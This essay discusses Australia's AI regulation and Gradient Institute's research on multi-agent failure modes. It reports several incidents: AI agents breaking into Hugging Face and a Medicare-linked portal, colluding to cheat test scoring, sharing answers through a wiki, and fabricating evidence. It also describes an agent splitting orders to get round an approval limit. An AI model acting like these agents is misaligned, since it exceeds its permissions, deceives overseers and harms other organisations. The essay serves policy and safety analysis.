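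The legal scholars Bello y Villarino and Fraser concede that last point but still think the Commission's view lacks support. In *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* (2026), they argue that it is hard to assign liability under existing law when a system acts partly on its own and nobody can say why it did what it did. They also point out that Australian courts have heard almost no test cases on AI in negligence, discrimination or consumer law. The Commission's position would be much stronger if regulators brought such cases and won. Repeated losses because regulators couldn't prove who was at fault would favour new law even for ordinary uses.

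### What Australia did next

At first the government's position was close to the Commission's on law and to the institute's on science. It announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 and published its National AI Plan on 2 December. The plan relied on existing laws, and the government abandoned the mandatory guardrails and its proposed permanent advisory body of AI experts.

In its reply to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, the Australian Government (2026) confirmed that existing laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It had given the AI Safety Institute A$29.8 million over four years to test frontier models and help ministers and regulators keep the law up to date, but no regulatory powers. The institute is similar to the body Gradient Institute had requested in a submission two months before the announcement. But others had been urging the Senate committee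 to back a safety institute since 2024, and there is no evidence that Gradient Institute's submission caused the decision.

The two institutes soon worked together. At the AI Safety Forum at the University of Sydney in July 2026, Charlton acknowledged Caetano and described a joint project on the risks of interacting AI agents, which Gradient Institute was due to present later in the programme. Charlton's reasoning on frontier risks had moved close to Gradient Institute's. He said governments must respond to risks before they have full evidence of them, because by the time the evidence is undeniable it may be too late.

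The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, then announced an Office of AI in his department and mandatory Australian standards for AI. On 20 August Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the opposition had proposed and the government supported. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) noted in *From patchwork to playbook* that Albanese hadn't said who the standards would apply to, and that the government expected to introduce legislation early in 2027.

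In September OpenAI told the government that one of its AI agents had gained unauthorised access in June to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The committee responded in October with early advice, described in Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies, and letting companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies get early access to them. The second proposal uses computing power as leverage, much as Caetano had suggested, because a country that hosts data centres can set terms for the training done there.

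Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October. Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*, describes an awkward exchange there. Walsh had written that the committee should have asked OpenAI harder questions, and the deputy chair demanded to know why he hadn't supplied any. It is unclear whether Simpson-Young or Caetano gave evidence.

On 10 November Albanese announced binding safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. The companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and report incidents quickly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach.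 Later that month, the joint committee's final report made more than 40 recommendations, including a permanent parliamentary committee on AI. None of these is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

The November plan resembles the institute's 2023 advice more than its 2025 advice, because it includes both binding standards for frontier developers and a body to enforce them. But White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, presents the measures as the government's response to the Medicare breach, and there's no sign that either submission influenced them.

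### Early rules or better measurement

Unpredictability can support either side of this argument, because a government that doesn't know what is coming may write rules for the wrong danger or learn about the real one too late. The technology scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma almost 50 years ago. Change is easy before anyone can see the need for it, but slow and expensive by the time the need is obvious.

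The Medicare breach gives some evidence for both sides. Waiting did limited damage because the effects on government systems were minor, and ministers could then design rules around a real case. But waiting for evidence depends on learning about incidents, and the government knew nothing about this one for about three months, until OpenAI told it. A review of AI uses in Australia would probably have missed the risk too, because the agent was OpenAI's own and not a product that an Australian organisation had chosen to use.

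The Commission's supporters could reply that a reporting duty needn't mention AI, because Parliament could require any company to report when its software breaks into someone else's system. That's a fair answer on reporting, but it is harder to see how a technology-neutral law could require independent evaluation of a frontier model.

The breach also suggests that Gradient Institute drew too sharp a line between building capacity and imposing rules. A safety institute without legal powers can test only what developers let it test. A narrow duty to report incidents and admit evaluators is a mandatory rule, but also one of the least burdensome ways to get the knowledge Gradient Institute wanted.

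Better evidence on timing would help settle the matter. Australia was consulting on AI rules by about 2022 and expects to have a bill in 2027. If dangerous abilities usually appear and spread in less time than that, measuring them will come too late unless regulators already have the power to act. If evaluators can reliably predict them several years ahead, waiting is much safer. Evidence on the drawbacks of early rules should come from the EU, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which already have AI laws. If companies there get new models later or use them less than similar companies elsewhere, that will support the Commission's warning.

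### Walsh and Weatherall

Some people close to the institute want more than it asked for in 2025. Walsh, whom the institute lists among its people, called for new AI laws at the National Press Club in February 2026. UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026) reports that he asked what makes Australia so special that it can enjoy AI's benefits without the laws other nations are introducing. He also criticised the government for shelving the permanent advisory group and investing too little in AI. By his figures, Canada had invested about six times as much as Australia over five years, and Singapore fifteen times.

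Walsh and the institute disagree about whether existing law is enough, as well as about timing. His examples were mostly harms from particular products, such as scam advertisements, AI companions, bad medical advice and software that makes fake nude images, which are the application risks that the institute wanted to leave to existing law in 2023. A few well-funded prosecutions would show more clearly than further reviews whether regulators could stop these harms by enforcing the laws they have. Walsh thinks Australia made the mistake of regulating social media too little, and that a generation of children was harmed as a result.

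Weatherall, a fellow of Gradient Institute, is closer to its 2025 position. In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026), she called the AI Safety Institute a critical step but questioned whether its budget, which averages about A$7.5 million a year, is enough. Singapore's equivalent gets around A$11 million a year, and the United Kingdom allocated around A$460 million to its own in its 2025 spending review. She also wanted a legal duty of care for online services, measures against digital exclusion, and computing power for public-interest research.

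Australia's institute can draw on shared testing methods under agreements it signed with its British and Canadian counterparts in May 2026, so budgets alone can't show how much funding is enough. A more useful test is whether it finds serious problems in frontier models that their developers and the larger institutes have missed, or at least has the staff to check their claims.

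## The case that safe agents can make an unsafe system

Laws on frontier AI mostly deal with one developer's models at a time. Gradient Institute's current research is about what happens when several AI agents work together. Its central claim is that checking each agent separately isn't enough, because "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents" (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*). Liam Carroll and Tiberio Caetano co-wrote the paper, and Bill Simpson-Young gave feedback on drafts.

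A multi-agent system is two or more AI agents whose actions affect one another. The 2025 report covers the simplest case, in which one organisation sets up and controls all the agents. It deals mostly with agents that make mistakes rather than agents that deceive people.

### Six ways a group can fail

The authors describe six failure modes, or recognisable ways in which a system goes wrong, and illustrate each with an invented example.

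- Cascading errors: a forecasting agent misreads a chart and predicts sales of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000, the planning agent books overtime and the logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks.
- Communication breakdown: an agent monitoring a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning out of danger but still fragile. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean repaired, and tells residents to use power normally. The surge in demand causes a worse blackout.
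- Shared blind spots, which the authors call monoculture collapse: five fraud-detection agents based on the same language model all overlook a new kind of fraud, and their agreement looks like confirmation.
- Conformity: one agent on a panel planning a product launch argues for social media advertising. The others go along with it and drop trade shows and business partnerships, which would have suited the market better.
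- Poor models of what other agents know: two agents learn that demand for old games consoles is about to jump. One orders a huge stock, expecting current prices to hold, while the other raises prices by 250%. Customers lose interest just as the consoles arrive.
- Conflicting goals: one agent has to keep products in stock, and another has to keep cash from being tied up in stock. When the second requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts.

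The last example supports the central claim best because neither agent makes a mistake. A cascade starts with one agent's error, so a better forecasting agent would have prevented it. Shared blind spots and conformity are easy to confuse because both produce false agreement. Hiding the agents' answers from each other until all have voted reduces conformity, but it doesn't prevent a mistake they would all have made independently.

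Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was little data on real failures. Their 2026 follow-up, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, includes a real case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. Another, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a matching name, and the agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four of them spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

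### Why agreement can mislead

Shared blind spots matter most when a company uses several agents to check the same work. Suppose three AI reviewers look for errors in documents. All three miss the same 5% of errors, and each independently misses 5% of the rest.

One reviewer misses: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%

All three miss: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 5.01%

All three miss, if their mistakes were unrelated: 0.0975³ ≈ 0.09%

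Out of 10,000 errors, about 501 get past all three reviewers. A manager who assumed that their mistakes were unrelated would expect about nine. A fourth reviewer of the same kind brings the total down to about 500, and adding more cannot bring it below that. Two reviewers with unrelated mistakes would miss only about 95, so adding one different reviewer to the first helps more than adding any number of the same kind.

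Gradient Institute's *Your First Gradient Brief* (2026), the first issue of its newsletter Gradient Briefs, led with this problem. It said that "true redundancy requires true diversity", and that such diversity is hard to achieve. Buying models from different companies may not be enough. The 2026 report cites Elliot Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would match a third of the time. The AI Village agents also came from different companies, but they still believed the imaginary list was real.

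A company can look for this problem by planting known errors and counting how many get past every reviewer. In the example above, about five of 100 planted errors would get through, whereas usually none would if the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. But this method finds only the blind spots that the person planting the errors thought to test.

### Testing the group

Much of the 2025 report is about validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. For example, a company might measure teamwork by counting the messages in which agents agree, but a group with a conformity problem would then score very well.

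Reid and colleagues also suggest asking whether a test covers the situations that matter, whether good results predict success on the real task, and whether those results hold outside the test setting. They ask what would happen if a company relied on a wrong result, since a flawed test can do more harm than no test if managers use it to justify a launch.

Because no single test answers all of this, the authors recommend testing in stages:

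1. Simulations put the agents in simplified situations, many times over, to see how they behave together.
2. A sandbox adds realistic conditions but keeps the agents isolated from the outside world.
3. A pilot gives them a small amount of real work under close human supervision.
4. Full deployment follows, with continued monitoring for known and unknown failures.

In the forecasting example, testers would put the false figure of 105,000 into the sandbox and add up the cost of everything the other agents did in response. They would also time how long a human manager took to trace the problem back to the chart. A pilot can still make the system look safer than it is, because the extra supervisors may fix problems that reappear when they leave.

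The authors also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor, so that a rate of 1% with a factor of five becomes 5%. This suggestion is weaker because they give no method for choosing the factor, and if the simulation shows no failures, the result is zero whatever the factor. Yet 300 runs without a failure are consistent with a true rate of about 1%. For rare failures, their advice to deliberately introduce problems, for instance by adding a faulty agent to the group, is better.

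### When agents meet other organisations' agents

The Australian AI Safety Institute commissioned the 2026 report from Gradient Institute and released it in August as its first publication, according to Gradient Institute's *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*. Dustin Venini joined the four earlier authors. The report divides multi-agent systems into three tiers by how much governance the interacting agents share.

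| Governance tier | Rules the agents share | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls every agent | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations agree on rules, or a platform sets them | Each organisation for its own agents; the platform or the parties together for dealings between agents |
| Open environments | No common authority, only voluntary standards | Each organisation can limit its own exposure; the rest needs standards bodies, public infrastructure or governments |

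A company's purchasing agent could pass through all three. At first it deals only with the company's other agents. A stock-control agent asks it to buy "more server parts", and it guesses which ones. The company can fix this by replacing free text with a form that makes the purchasing agent ask when a field is blank. The company can also record every step, check the agent's authority before each payment and switch the agent off.

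The company then sends the agent to an online marketplace to negotiate with sellers' agents. In an example from the report, the company authorises $20,000 by mistake and lowers the limit to $10,000 during the negotiations. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company could have prevented this by making the agent check again before closing the deal. Afterwards, the company can't cancel the deal on its own, because the seller may already have shipped the goods. Only the marketplace can give every buyer a cooling-off period or settle the dispute.

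The sellers' agents may also keep prices high without communicating. Each can learn that rivals match its price cuts, which makes cutting prices pointless. The report cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms weren't language models, but Reid and colleagues also cite simulations in which language models also kept prices high. The sellers profit at their customers' expense, so they have little reason to stop it. This is a strong argument for giving the marketplace or a regulator a role.

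Finally, the purchasing agent picks a product-comparison tool from a public directory on the open internet. The tool might favour certain products or copy the company's data, and nobody is responsible for removing it. Other agents may well have written it. The UK AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 62% of one common type of agent tool in early 2026, up from 6% a year earlier. A seller with good reviews may be a single agent that registered many identities and used them to praise itself. The company can cap spending and treat every tool and seller as untrustworthy, but it can't create a reliable identity system for everyone else's agents, and at the time of the report no widely trusted body issued such identities.

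An organisation can enter a tier without choosing to operate there, as the authors show, although they describe entry as a choice. Suppose a company builds a customer-service agent to talk to people, and a customer sends an agent of their own. The company has changed nothing, but its system now includes an agent it doesn't control.

The report is a selective synthesis of other people's evidence, much of it from simulations, and doesn't cover dealings between two consumers' agents. It identifies the gaps that companies can't close alone, but it doesn't recommend policies, say whether governments should close those gaps, or say which gap matters most.

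### The agent swarms of 2026

The 2025 paper correctly predicted that a spectacular public failure would come soon. *When single AI agents become a swarm*, a 2026 explainer from Gradient Institute, describes several cases in which agents inside AI companies, "each meant to work alone", began working together without being told to.

The largest happened in July, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test. According to the explainer, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and around 700 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that investigated the attack, gives nearly the same figures, but it includes files as well as messages in the 70,000, and it says that 700 agents took part in the attack, not that each of them broke in.

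In another case, agents used a disused German wiki to share answers to a timed test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) puts their number in the thousands. According to Clark's *Import AI 472* (2026), OpenAI later acknowledged the incident.

Some of what happened at Hugging Face fits the institute's failure modes. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an agent that, in its written reasoning, gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue the attack. That looks like conformity, although the institute's 2025 report warns that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

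The incidents fit less well in other ways. The 2025 report predicted that most failures would come from agents that weren't capable enough, but these agents were very capable. They also weren't clearly safe to begin with. METR found that they worked together on ways to cheat the test's automatic scoring, and some may have tried to cheat alone. The attack is therefore better evidence that working in groups increases the damage agents can do than it is evidence that safe agents can form a dangerous group.

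The OpenAI case also weakens the idea that organisations choose their governance tier. OpenAI meant to run many separate agents but ended up with a multi-agent system that reached another company. Based on the figures in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), no more than about 6% of the agents joined the group, so testing a few agents separately could easily have missed this behaviour.

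### Better agents and better security

One objection to the institute's argument is that most companies don't need groups of agents. Yubin Kim and colleagues tested different arrangements of agents in 2025 and, according to the blogger petroslamb, found that using several agents on a fixed budget made results worse on average. The institute partly agrees, and its 2026 report advises companies to consider whether a fixed sequence of steps would do the job without an autonomous agent. The institute also consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups, and found that organisations rarely connected agents to each other by design.

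That may not last. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that a team of agents beat a single agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal test of research tasks, and predicts that such teams will spread. This is consistent with Kim's result if teams do better mainly because they use more computing. Such teams are also getting easier to build. In November, Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) showed how to train agents to communicate with about $50 of computing.

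Another objection is that ordinary security would be enough. Rao describes a dispute over the Hugging Face attack: some see the beginnings of a machine civilisation, while others see poor isolation, exposed passwords and excessive permissions. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* (2026), Newport argued that an "agent swarm" is mostly a way of splitting a large task into smaller prompts. He later added that this described ordinary coding tools and was misleading about the Hugging Face case.

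The security sceptics are probably right that better isolation would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. But METR found that the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. A security team that assumed each agent was working alone would underestimate the threat.

Security measures also can't prevent problems that involve no break-in. The agent that splits its orders is using permissions it already has, and the sellers' agents are responding to public prices. More capable agents might do both more effectively. Anthropic similarly warns that quirks that are harmless in individual agents could combine to cause harm. It adds that researchers know very little about how agents behave together in real settings.

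Researchers could help settle this by running the same agents separately and in groups, with the same tasks, permissions and total budget. If the groups' failures are no more common or serious than the individual failure rates predict, better agents should be enough. If the failures are much worse even with good security, the institute is right that companies have to test the whole system.

### Whether companies should go ahead

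Simpson-Young's public position is that companies should deploy multi-agent systems responsibly rather than avoid them. The 2025 report similarly says that the immaturity of the field "does not mean organisations should delay".

This is reasonable advice for a company that controls all its agents, gives them narrow tasks and can undo their mistakes. Such a company can test them in stages and stop when something goes wrong. The advice also works in a marketplace with cooling-off periods and a fair way to settle disputes.

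It is harder to reconcile with the open problems in the 2026 report. Even within one organisation, there are no established standards for testing a group of agents, and companies rarely share information about failures. Risk assessors normally want a list of everything a system will do, which nobody can write for a general-purpose agent. The report suggests that companies might judge such an agent like an apprentice, on its record over time, but notes that an employer can hold an apprentice responsible for a mistake, but not an agent.

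The problems are worse on the open internet, because much of the protection a company would need doesn't exist there. Gradient Institute says trust in AI should be "proportionate to the evidence", and there is little evidence that a general-purpose agent can deal safely with unknown agents. By that standard, the responsible decision will often be to keep the agent off the open internet or restrict it to a few simple tasks. The 2026 report allows for both, so Simpson-Young's advice is consistent with it only if deploying responsibly includes sometimes deciding not to deploy.

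Advice to individual companies also can't solve problems that companies create together. If several companies' agents draw on the same limited resource, a company that tells its agents to use less leaves more for its competitors. The 2026 report concludes that limits on use have to come from the shared rules, so a careful company needs a marketplace or regulator to hold its competitors to the same limits.
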